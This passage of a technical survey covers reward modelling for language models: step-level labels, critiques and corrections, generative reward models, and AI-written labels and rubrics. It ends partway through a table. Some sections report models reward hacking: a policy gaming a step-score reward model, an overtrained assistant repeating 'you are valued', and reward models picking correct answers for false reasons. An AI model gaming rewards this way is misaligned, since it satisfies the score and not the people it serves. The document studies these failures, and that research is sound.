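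The process model's score for a whole solution is the product of its probabilities that each step is correct, so ten steps at 95% each give a score of 0.60. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model.

The two models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled test on smaller models. They used their largest process model in place of the raters to label identical sets of solutions, either step by step or as a whole. Models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference because that study used few step labels and many outcome labels.

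### Estimating step labels automatically

Human step labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, estimated them from final answers. The procedure has four stages:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a step-by-step solution.
2. Cut the solution off after a step and have a language model continue from there eight times.
3. Count how many continuations reach the known answer.
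4. Label the step with that fraction (a soft label), or call it good if at least one continuation succeeds (a hard label).

Suppose Ana buys four packs of six pens and gives away five, so she has 19 left. A solution's first step, "4 × 6 = 24", is right, but its second, "24 − 5 = 18", is wrong. If seven continuations from the second step accept 18 and one redoes the subtraction and reaches 19, the step's soft label is 0.125, but its hard label is "good". The opposite error happens on difficult problems. If the model can finish correctly from a sound step only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight continuations will fail and the step's hard label will be "bad".

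The researchers trained their step model on hard labels, and it still outperformed a model trained on outcome labels. When choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the step model reached 44.5% accuracy on the harder of two datasets, compared with 40.4% for the outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. As a reward for training the smaller Mistral-7B, the step model raised accuracy on that dataset from 28.6% to 33.0%, while the outcome model raised it to 31.3%.

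These tests measured final answers. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also tested whether such models can find the first faulty step. They report an F1 score, which here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the faulty step (F1) | Choosing the best of 8 solutions |
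|---|---|---|---|
| People (Lightman and colleagues' data) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| An AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses between the last two columns. Continuations estimate whether a solution can still reach the right answer, which is close to what the best-of-8 test measures. They don't estimate whether the current step is correct. On the hardest problems, the model trained on continuations found the faulty step in only 12% of faulty solutions, against 30% for the model trained on human labels. A developer who looked only at the best-of-8 results would choose the labels that were worst for locating errors. None of the models chose solutions better than a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

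Zhang and colleagues improved the estimated labels by keeping only solutions where the continuations and the AI judge agreed on where the error was. This kept about 40% of the data and worked as well as using the AI judge's labels on all of it. *SCAN* (2025) identifies the computation required as a second problem with estimation. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80.

Some newer methods need no step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a generative reward model judges every step and then the whole solution, but training rewards only the final verdict. The method assumes that checking steps helps predict the outcome, as Uesato and colleagues found in grade-school mathematics. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a related system, PRIME, which derives step rewards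 from outcome labels while the policy trains.

### When a program can check the final answer

If a program can check every final answer, the policy can train on the result without a reward model, so step rewards have to add something to an already reliable signal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) studies what they can add in GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from the problem. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a two-thirds chance of failing eight times in a row. With a 7-billion-parameter model, every sampled answer failed on 41.7% of the training problems, and on 39.3% after one pass of training.

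VeriGate uses a process reward model only on these problems and otherwise relies on the checker. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its average accuracy over six benchmarks was 43.6%, compared with 42.0% for ordinary GRPO. With a smaller model, it was 27.8%, compared with 24.8%. The paper's reported gains of about 12% and 20% are averages of relative improvements. Most of the 12% comes from a relative gain of about 50% on one benchmark, where the larger model solved three problems out of 30 instead of two.

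Using step scores in place of the checker led to reward hacking. The smaller model's accuracy on one benchmark was 14.2%, compared with 39.8% with the checker, though the larger model lost less than a percentage point. On a set of hard problems, answers from a policy trained on step scores averaged 0.51 on the reward model used in training but only 0.03 on an independent one. With VeriGate, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. The policy still solved fewer than 2% of these problems with either method, so VeriGate reduced the hacking without making the policy better at solving them.

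Other recent work is also discouraging. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many kinds of step reward it tried helped, across three model sizes and two datasets. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using a learned judge of steps makes it possible again to game the reward, which a checker had prevented. It proposes programmed checks on each step instead, but these require steps with a formal structure, which most written answers lack.

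Step labels therefore add little to final-answer accuracy when a reliable checker can verify the answer. They are more useful when people will read or rely on the reasoning, because the checker accepts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

### When finer feedback gave a worse model

More detail can also make a reward model worse. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied about 5,000 AI-generated images that people had rated for overall satisfaction. One reward model learned to predict these ratings directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was photorealistic or matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined them into an overall score. The direct model predicted people's ratings better when trained on the same number of images. Its advantage was larger when the models had the same labelling budget, assuming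 every attribute label costs the same.

However, when people compared the images favoured by the two kinds of model, they preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9% of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time.

A second experiment suggests a likely cause. Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with a rule based on three known attributes. A model trained on those three attributes beat the direct model, adding further attributes helped little, and training only on other attributes made the results much worse. Fine-grained feedback helped when it covered the qualities that decided the overall judgement, and in the first experiment nobody knew which qualities those were.

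The study gives only indirect evidence about marking locations, because its labels described the whole image. The attribute scores also came from AI systems and may differ from the scores people would have given, and the simple method of combining attributes may have lost information. But the study's concern about labelling time applies to any detailed label. People took 53 seconds on average to judge which of two images was better overall, and 186 seconds in total to judge all eight image-quality attributes.

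### Whether the reward model can find the error

A localised label helps the policy only if the reward model can place similar labels on new answers. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a reward model that writes a critique and then quotes good and poor phrases from the answer. Each token in a good phrase scores +1, each token in a poor phrase −1, and the rest 0. GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the reference labels for the test. In the table, precision is the share of tokens the reward model labelled poor that GPT-4o also labelled poor, and recall is the share of tokens GPT-4o labelled poor that the reward model also labelled poor.

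| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 84% | 71% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 58% | 43% |
| Open-ended questions | 46% | 22% |

GPT-4o marked 812 poor phrases in answers to open-ended questions. The reward model marked 528, of which 167 matched GPT-4o's exactly and 274 partly, so it missed at least 45% of the phrases GPT-4o marked. In code, where faults were easier to locate, 55% of the reward model's error-correction segments matched GPT-4o's exactly, and 79% overlapped them by at least 90%. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, which may itself have missed errors.

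Even so, the policies trained on these marks did better than those trained on a single score. Average accuracy on four programming tests rose from 62.5% to 66.1%, and the win rate on a test of open-ended answers rose from 32.4% to 34.7%. False marks seem to do more harm than missing ones. When GPT-4o labelled answers without reasoning first, the resulting reward model found more of the poor tokens in both tasks, but a larger share of its marks were wrong, and the policies did worse than those trained on a single score. In the Moon answer, failing to mark "Michael Collins" leaves an error unpunished, but marking "Neil Armstrong" as poor teaches the policy to remove a correct name.

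Marking more text did not help either. Wang and colleagues tried labels that covered about 70% of the tokens in the summaries, instead of selected phrases that covered about 30%. With the broader labels, the policy's overlap with human-written summaries was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.291 with the selected phrases and 0.195 before reinforcement learning.

### A rule for paying for locations

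Localised labels are worth paying for when answers are long and mostly right, and no program can check the quality that matters. Raters should mark the smallest unit they agree on, usually a sentence or a step, and look for errors that would change the overall judgement. They can stop at the first error if the rest of the answer depends on it.

Before paying for a full dataset, a developer can use a few hundred answers to test whether marking errors is worth the money. The developer trains one reward model on the marked errors and another on the whole-answer labels that raters could produce in the same number of hours. If the first model doesn't locate errors in new answers with good precision, or is no better than the second at telling sound answers from flawed ones, the money is better spent on more whole-answer labels.

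## Written critiques and corrections

A critique explains what is wrong with an answer, and a correction repairs it. Neither is a score, so a developer has to convert it into training data. There are four main ways to do this:

| Feedback | What the developer makes from it | What trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A comparison in which the corrected answer beats the original | A reward model |
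| Correction | A text to imitate | The policy |
| Critique | A revised answer, which a language model writes by following the critique | The policy |
| Critique | A standard for judging the critiques that a model writes | A generative reward model |

A critique can also be an extra input to a reward model. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) proposes adding a model-written critique to each training example, so that the reward model can use an assessment of the answer when scoring it.

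### Preferring the corrected answer

A corrected answer and its original form a comparison pair, so the usual Bradley–Terry loss applies. If the editor of answer A in the Moon example only replaces Collins's name with Aldrin's, a reward model can only use the name to tell the two versions apart. But an editor may also shorten a sentence, add a line about what Collins did in orbit and put the dates in bold. The edited version is labelled as better in every pair, so any habit that the editors share predicts the label as well as the correction does. The habit may also be easier to learn, because it stays the same from pair to pair while the corrections differ.

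Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, collected critiques and corrections from more than 7,000 people, and their data show how much editing can change an answer. They worked in three stages:

1. Three to five people wrote a critique of each answer. They could check facts online but could not use a language model.
2. The researchers set aside answers that most critics had called perfect, which needed no editing, or not helpful at all, which needed a complete rewrite.
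3. A separate group of people edited the remaining answers by following the critiques, and wrote a summary of their changes.

This produced critiques of 81,642 answers and edited versions of 14,461. Editing made answers to coding questions 782 characters (35%) longer on average, probably because editors added comments, explanations and code for unusual cases. A reward model trained to prefer these edits could therefore do well on many pairs by preferring longer code. The average change was much smaller for general questions (34 characters longer), science questions (28 shorter) and questions in other languages (91 shorter).

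Having different people write the critiques and the edits lets researchers check whether an edit followed the critique. Many early edits did not, because the editors had changed what they themselves thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues had these answers edited again and paired the good edits with the bad ones. Both answers in such a pair have been edited, so a reward model can't identify the better one just by detecting signs of editing. It might still rely on length, since the good edits were about 155 characters longer on average.

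The researchers also trained a model to edit answers by imitating the human edits, but it often returned the original unchanged. They suggest this happened because human editors keep most of an answer's words, so a model can predict most of the text correctly by copying. For the Moon answer, copying would get every word right except the name that needed correcting.

Developers can reduce these problems by asking editors to change only what the critique mentions. They can also test a trained reward model on answers that an editor has polished without fixing the errors. If the model scores these well above the originals, it has probably learned to reward the editors' style.

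### Edits that users make anyway

Paid editors are expensive, but many users of deployed systems correct outputs as part of their work. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to use these logged edits, either as texts to imitate or as texts preferred over the original outputs. It also warns that the users who made the edits may want different things from later users.

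A user may also have information that the model had no access to. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes on 30,000 medical visits. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's inputs did not support. For example, a clinician might have added a test result that arrived after the visit. The addition may well be true, but a model that learns to write such notes without seeing the result has to invent one. A reward model trained on the same edits could learn to favour notes with specific results, whether or not anything supports them.

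Jeong and colleagues classify each edit by whether it changes clinical content, whether the model's inputs support it, and whether it reflects one clinician's taste or a more general standard. Their filter undoes unsupported edits and those that reflect personal taste, and keeps the rest for training. Models trained on unfiltered edits came closer to clinicians' own summaries but included more unsupported content. Filtering kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported content.

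Real clinical edits are not public, so the training experiment used simulated ones. A language model edited AI drafts of 5,821 hospital summaries to match what clinicians had written. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of these edits and found them all reasonable. The experiment therefore supports filtering in principle but doesn't show how well the filter would work on real edits from a hospital's logs.

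Users' written comments need similar sorting. Someone might reply to answer A, "Collins never walked on the Moon, and please make it simpler, it's for my six-year-old." The correction applies to everyone who asks the question, but the request for a simpler answer applies only to this user. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) uses a language model to split each comment into points and classify each point as a reusable correction, a refinement that applies only under certain conditions, or nothing to learn from.

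### Turning a critique into a better answer

Training on written feedback predates most of these datasets. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had a language model write several revisions of an output using a person's feedback. A language model then picked the revision that best incorporated the feedback, and the researchers trained the original model to produce it. On summarisation, this worked better than training on summaries written by people, and adding comparisons improved the results further. The method depends on a model that can follow feedback. An earlier version, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), tested whether models could remove up to three named words from a sentence. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time.

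A more recent method, Critique-GRPO, shows what critiques can add when scores have stopped helping. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its accuracy stopped improving after about 120 training steps, and using eight times as many problems made no significant difference. The trained model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training problems. The researchers then gave it one of three kinds of feedback on these failures and asked it to try again:

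| Feedback on the failed solution | Problems then solved |
|---|---|
| "The solution is incorrect" | 7.1% |
| The same, with the correct final answer | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique by an AI model | 55.4% |

Even the correct final answer did not help without an explanation of what had gone wrong. However, a step-by-step critique can include the correct calculation, so some of the improvement may come from the critic solving part of the problem.

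Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the difference. If a solution has five steps with ten options each, a learner told only whether the whole solution is right may have to search through 100,000 (10⁵) possibilities. If the critique identifies the first wrong step, the learner can fix one step at a time, in at most 50 (5 × 10) tries. If it also supplies the right step, five corrections are enough. The example assumes that every critique is accurate, but it illustrates that when there are many possible answers, locating or correcting an error can be much more useful than only judging the whole solution.

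Critique-GRPO uses critiques only when all of the model's first attempts at a problem fail. The model revises those attempts, and training then uses some of the revisions alongside the originals. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, this raised average accuracy on eight reasoning tests by about 4.5% compared with training on scores alone. The method trains the policy directly. These experiments used problems with known answers, but scoring most written answers requires a reward model.

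### Right choices for wrong reasons

A generative reward model that compares two answers can choose correctly half the time by guessing. If the answers differ only in a name, for example, the model might correctly choose answer B but give the false reason that "B is better organised". Training that rewards correct choices will reinforce the false reason too.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* introduced a measure of this problem, outcome–process inconsistency, along with a training method called RM-NLHF. The measure is the share of a model's correct choices that come with a poor critique. To calculate it, an AI judge lists the main arguments in the model's critique and in a human critique of the same pair, counts how many match, and computes an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two fractions:

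- precision, the share of the model's arguments that match a human one
- recall, the share of the human arguments that the model found

A critique counts as poor if its F1 is 0.5 or less. For the Moon answers, the decisive human argument is that Collins did not walk on the surface. A critique that makes this point and one irrelevant point has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. With two irrelevant points, its F1 falls to 0.5, so it counts as poor.

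On HelpSteer3 data, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with poor critiques. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the figure was 44%. Correct answers with poor reasoning were very rare when the models solved mathematics problems, where a guess is seldom right.

Training on choices alone can make a model's reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split human critiques into separate reasons and measured how many of them a model's critique recovered. After training on choices alone, the score fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", which usually means a model hiding its real aims during training, but their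 results show only a model finding shortcuts.

These shortcuts matter once a policy starts training against the reward model. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models that chose the better answer about equally often on HelpSteer3 data (74.7% and 74.1% of the time). The first gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, and the second for 40%. When they trained the same policy against each model, reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on independent tests collapsed with the first model and kept improving with the second.

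Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested, the share of pairs on which a model chose correctly and gave a sound reason correlated at 0.95 with the trained policy's performance, while accuracy on choices alone correlated at 0.37. This is strong evidence, but it comes from a handful of models and relies on Gemini 3 Pro both to write the reference reasons and to judge whether each model's reasons matched them. Gemini 3 Pro's own rate of unsound reasons was the lowest, at 5.6%, which may partly reflect agreement with itself.

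### Reducing a critique to one number

RM-NLHF, R-Align and RC-GRPO (the training method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*) all reward a generative reward model for its reasons as well as its choice. Each uses a single number to score the model's critique against a reference critique, and gives no credit for the critique if the choice is wrong.

| Method | How it judges the critique | Reward for a correct choice |
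|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | F1 on the main arguments, with a pass above 0.5 | 1, plus a bonus for a pass |
| RC-GRPO | Matches with human reasons, worth more near the top of the model's list | The matching score, from 0 to 1 |
| R-Align | An AI judge's yes or no on whether it captures the key reasons | 1 for yes, 0 for no |

RC-GRPO uses average precision as its score. Suppose the human critique of the Moon answers gives two reasons, and the model finds only one of them. The score is 1/2 if that reason comes first in the model's list, and 1/4 if it comes second, after a remark about layout. This encourages the model to put the important flaw first.

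The methods differ in how they reward a correct choice when its critique doesn't match the reference. RM-NLHF still gives a reward of 1, but RC-GRPO and R-Align give no reward, the same as for a wrong choice. Their stricter rule discourages guessing, but it also penalises a sound reason that the reference leaves out.

An AI judge can assess a critique more accurately when it has a human critique to compare it with. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports a small test of this with 49 examples. GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was sound, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with those in a human critique.

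Most preference data, however, have no human critiques. R-Align has Gemini 3 Pro write references for these pairs, so the supply is unlimited, but no person has explained the preference. RM-NLHF trains a second model on the pairs with human critiques to predict the reward for pairs without them, and keeps updating it as the reward model's critiques change. A simpler method, which rewarded critiques on pairs with human critiques and choices on the rest, gave worse results than rewarding choices on every pair.

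All three methods beat label-only training in their own papers. RC-GRPO raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9%. R-Align reduced the share of correct choices with unsound reasons from 47% to 29% on HelpSteer3 data, although accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. RM-NLHF averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the reward for critiques.

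### EnGRICH

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a single number wastes most of a critique. A score of 0.5 doesn't tell the model which point it missed. Their method keeps the points separate with the help of two extra models, which developers need only during training:

- **The rubric generator** reads the question and both answers and lists up to five keypoints, the specific claims that a good critique of this pair should make.
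- **The verifier** compares a critique with the list and marks each keypoint as matched, missing or incorrect. "Incorrect" means that the critique contradicts the keypoint.

A large language model turns human critiques into lists of keypoints, and the rubric generator learns to produce similar lists without seeing the critiques. This lets it write lists for pairs that no person has critiqued. The verifier learns from labels provided by the same large language model.

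If m keypoints are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, precision is m / (m + e) and recall is m / (m + u + e). Their harmonic mean is the critique's score:

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An incorrect keypoint lowers the reward more than a missing one because it reduces both precision and recall. The reward is −1 for output in the wrong format, 0 for a wrong choice and 1 + 0.5 × Keypoint-F1 for a correct choice. Suppose the rubric for the Moon answers has three keypoints: answer A wrongly puts Collins on the surface, answer B correctly names Aldrin, and answer A's dates are right. The table shows four critiques that all choose B.

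| Critique | m | u | e | Keypoint-F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all three points | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Makes the first two and omits the dates | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Makes the first two but calls A's dates wrong | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| "B is better organised" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Label-only training would give all four critiques the same reward. But Keypoint-F1 counts only the keypoints in the rubric, so a critique that makes all three points and adds a false claim about something else still gets a full score.

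EnGRICH also uses the keypoints when the reward model gets a pair completely wrong. The model writes eight critiques for each pair, each with a choice of the better answer. If all eight choices are wrong, the model has nothing to learn from, a problem that VeriGate and Critique-GRPO address for policies. EnGRICH then picks one of the critiques at random and shows the model which keypoints that critique missed or got wrong, without revealing which answer is better. If the revised critique leads to the correct choice, it replaces the failed one in training, and the model learns to produce it from the question and answers alone.

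The rubric generator also continues to learn during training. It writes several rubrics for a pair, and the verifier scores the same eight critiques against each one. A rubric gets a higher reward if its scores rank critiques with correct choices above those with wrong choices. For human-critiqued pairs, the reward is also higher if the scores put the critiques in the same order as scores based on the human critique's keypoints.

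### What 12,000 human critiques added

Li and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with human critiques from HelpSteer3 and 48,000 had only a label for the better answer. They trained two models in several ways and averaged their scores over seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
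| Labels only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH beat label-only training by about three points with both models. RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO roughly matched label-only training or did slightly worse, though their own papers report better results. RC-GRPO was at a disadvantage because it needs human reasons and so trained on only the 12,000 critiqued pairs.

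Directly imitating the human critiques lowered the Qwen model's average by 1.5 points but raised the Gemma model's by 2.1, so imitating good critiques does not always help. Imitation rewards a model for reproducing the critic's wording, while Keypoint-F1 rewards it for making the same points in any words.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the average over the seven benchmarks and then the outcome–process inconsistency on HelpSteer3 data, where lower is better.

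| Version | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.2 (28%) | 70.3 (17%) |
| No Keypoint-F1 in the reward | 66.9 (34%) | 68.2 (26%) |
| No revision of failed critiques | 68.3 (30%) | 69.3 (20%) |
| Rubric generator stops learning early | 66.2 (34%) | 66.7 (23%) |
| Keypoints used only on the 12,000 critiqued pairs | 67.2 (33%) | 67.4 (22%) |

Removing Keypoint-F1 reduced the quality of the critiques the most, but accuracy fell most when the rubric generator stopped learning after its initial training on human critiques. With Gemma, accuracy then fell below that of training on labels alone. Using keypoints only on the critiqued pairs also eliminated the advantage over labels alone with Gemma, and most of it with Qwen. The human critiques were valuable mainly because the method could extend them to other data, and it needed the 48,000 labels to do that well.

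To measure the effect of human critiques, Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 labels and trained with 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 critiques. They report that accuracy and the quality of the critiques and rubrics all improved as the number rose, and that even the smaller sets brought gains. The verifier was nearly as accurate without any human critiques, so the main benefit was teaching the rubric generator what to look for. A developer with a limited budget could therefore start with critiques for a few thousand pairs and buy more only if accuracy on held-out data is still rising.

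Policies trained with the Gemma reward models also showed the improvement. After 100 steps of training, a policy trained with EnGRICH followed checkable instructions 87.1% of the time, compared with 83.7% for one trained with the label-only reward model and 84.8% before training. The EnGRICH policy also scored higher on tests of open-ended answers and creative writing.

EnGRICH's critiques could still be better as a form of oversight. Between a sixth and just over a quarter of its correct choices came with a poor critique, and its F1 against the separate points in human critiques was about 0.18 with Qwen and 0.19 with Gemma. The F1 may be low partly because EnGRICH gave sound reasons that the human critics didn't write down. But people who read these critiques to learn why an answer scored well, including raters who see them before judging, cannot assume that a correct choice comes with the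 right explanation.

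## Letting an AI system do the labelling

Some of the methods above use a language model to judge critiques or write reference reasons. A developer can also use one to produce every label and have people read only a sample. AI labels cost far less than human ones, and on several tasks they have produced equally good policies. But the labeller is often closely related to the model it judges, and related models tend to make the same mistakes.

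### How to produce an AI label

An AI labeller is usually a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions, with no special training for the task. The procedure here is based on the one that Lee, Phatale and colleagues used in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023):

1. Write the standard. This can be one sentence ("choose the more accurate answer"), a list of principles, or a rubric, which is a checklist for a particular question.
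2. Build the prompt from the standard, a few worked examples if they help, the question with its two answers, and an ending such as "Preferred answer =".
3. If reasoning helps, have the model explain which answer is better, add the explanation to the prompt and then ask for the choice.
4. Read the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as its next token, and divide each by their sum.
5. Swap the two answers, ask again and average the results.
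6. Compare a sample of the labels with human labels, and revise the prompt if they disagree too often.

Suppose answer A comes first in the Moon example, and the labeller gives "2" a probability of 0.56 and "1" a probability of 0.24, with the rest on other tokens. B then gets 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. When B comes first, it gets 0.90. The average, 0.80, is a soft label that can replace Z in the graded-comparison loss that Liu and colleagues proposed. The loss is then lowest when the reward model scores B about 1.4 points above A (log(0.8 / 0.2)). With a hard label of 1, training would keep pushing the scores apart.

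Swapping the order of the answers guards against a preference for one position. A labeller that gave 0.6 to whichever answer came first would give B 0.4 when it came second and 0.6 when it came first, which averages to a tie. The reward model would then learn nothing useful or false from that pair.

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones when the labeller chose without reasoning first. Reasoning makes soft labels harder to obtain, because the labeller usually says which response is better in its explanation, and the probabilities that follow are close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which made the trained policy's answers less extreme.

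A developer who cannot see token probabilities can ask the same question several times and use the share of answers choosing an option as the label. If eight of ten answers choose B, the label is 0.8. The evidence on repeated sampling is mixed. Averaging five samples slightly improved accuracy on Bai and colleagues' test questions. In Lee and colleagues' tests, averaging 16 samples lowered the AI labeller's agreement with human labels from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with the largest drop at the most random setting.

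The best prompt also depends on the task. For summaries, a bare instruction gave 76.1% agreement with human labels. Detailed definitions and reasoning raised this to 78.0%, while detailed definitions with eight examples lowered it to 69.8%. For harmlessness, two examples raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%. Small differences in agreement can matter. People preferred the policy trained on the 78.0% labels to the one trained on the 76.1% labels in 59% of comparisons.

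The AI labeller's 78% agreement with human raters is not directly comparable with the rate at which people agree with one another on the summary dataset, which is about 73–77%. Lee and colleagues measured the labeller only on pairs where the human rater had been very confident, and those pairs are probably easier. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the labeller is at least as reliable as a person.

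### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

AI labelling became a standard method after Bai and colleagues introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. They started with an assistant trained to be helpful and wanted to make it harmless without human labels of harm. They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The final training set had 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

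Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm. The choice of labeller may explain only part of this difference, because the AI-trained assistant's principles were closer to the test's instructions. Raters in the test were instructed to prefer an answer that explained its objection, whereas the earlier human raters had just chosen the less harmful answer and had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The AI-trained assistant also showed signs of reward hacking when trained for too long, such as telling users "you are valued" in reply to most of the provocative questions.

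Lee and colleagues made a more direct comparison a year later. They trained one reward model on AI labels and another on human labels for each of three tasks, then trained a policy against each. This use of AI labels is known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. People then judged the results:

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | 71% | 73% |
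| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting policy's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers judged harmless (starting policy: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, raters chose the policy trained with AI labels over the one trained with human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. The policies were equally good even though the reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences more accurately on every task (79.3% against 74.2% for summaries). Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect how useful it is for training.

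By one estimate, an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label costs $0.67. The AI figure covers judging each pair of responses in both orders and writing out the reasoning. The estimate uses 2023 prices and leaves out the work of writing prompts and training raters.

The labeller's size made a large difference to how often it agreed with human labels. Agreement was 78.0% for the largest model, 73.8% for the middle one and 62.7% for the smallest. Even so, in 68% of comparisons, people preferred summaries from a policy trained with the smallest labeller to those from the starting policy.

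Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model. During training, the labeller scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the labeller gave each one. People preferred this policy's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length, over those of a policy trained through a reward model with the same small labeller. The drawback is that the labeller has to run on every answer in training. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* reports that newer judges that reason also need much more computation than ordinary reward models, though they cope better with unfamiliar answers. Its method therefore uses them only for pairs the reward model is uncertain about.

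### Rubrics as rewards

An instruction to choose the better answer leaves the labeller to decide what "better" means. A rubric spells it out for each question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually by working from a reference answer. A second model then checked the policy's answers against them. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

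reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, a rubric for the Moon question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: names Armstrong and Aldrin as the moonwalkers | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pitfall: avoids putting Collins on the surface | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
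| Important: gives the date of the landing | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Optional: gives the date of the return | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

Answer A gets 1.0 / 2.9 = 0.34 and answer B gets 1. A developer can also see which criteria A failed.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall from a looser version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians:

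| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A 1–10 rating with no rubric | 23.9% |
| A 1–10 rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

AI-written rubrics did about as well as human ones, but only when the model writing them had a reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria for every question did worse than rubrics written for each question.

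The size of the gains is less certain, because GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards in training and judged the final answers. A policy could therefore raise its score by learning to exploit GPT-4o mini's errors. Scores were also higher on a multiple-choice science test, where the answer key largely avoids this problem, but only by about 7% in relative terms over the 1–10 rating without a rubric.

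Developers now use rubrics to supplement automatic checks as well as to replace them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one project that used automatic checks for problems with a known answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The project got better results with both than with either alone. Another project uses rubrics to penalise faulty mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss.

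### What people still supply

Even a pipeline with no human labels in one part of its training data depends on people elsewhere:

| Project | What people supplied for training | What people supplied for testing |
|---|---|---|
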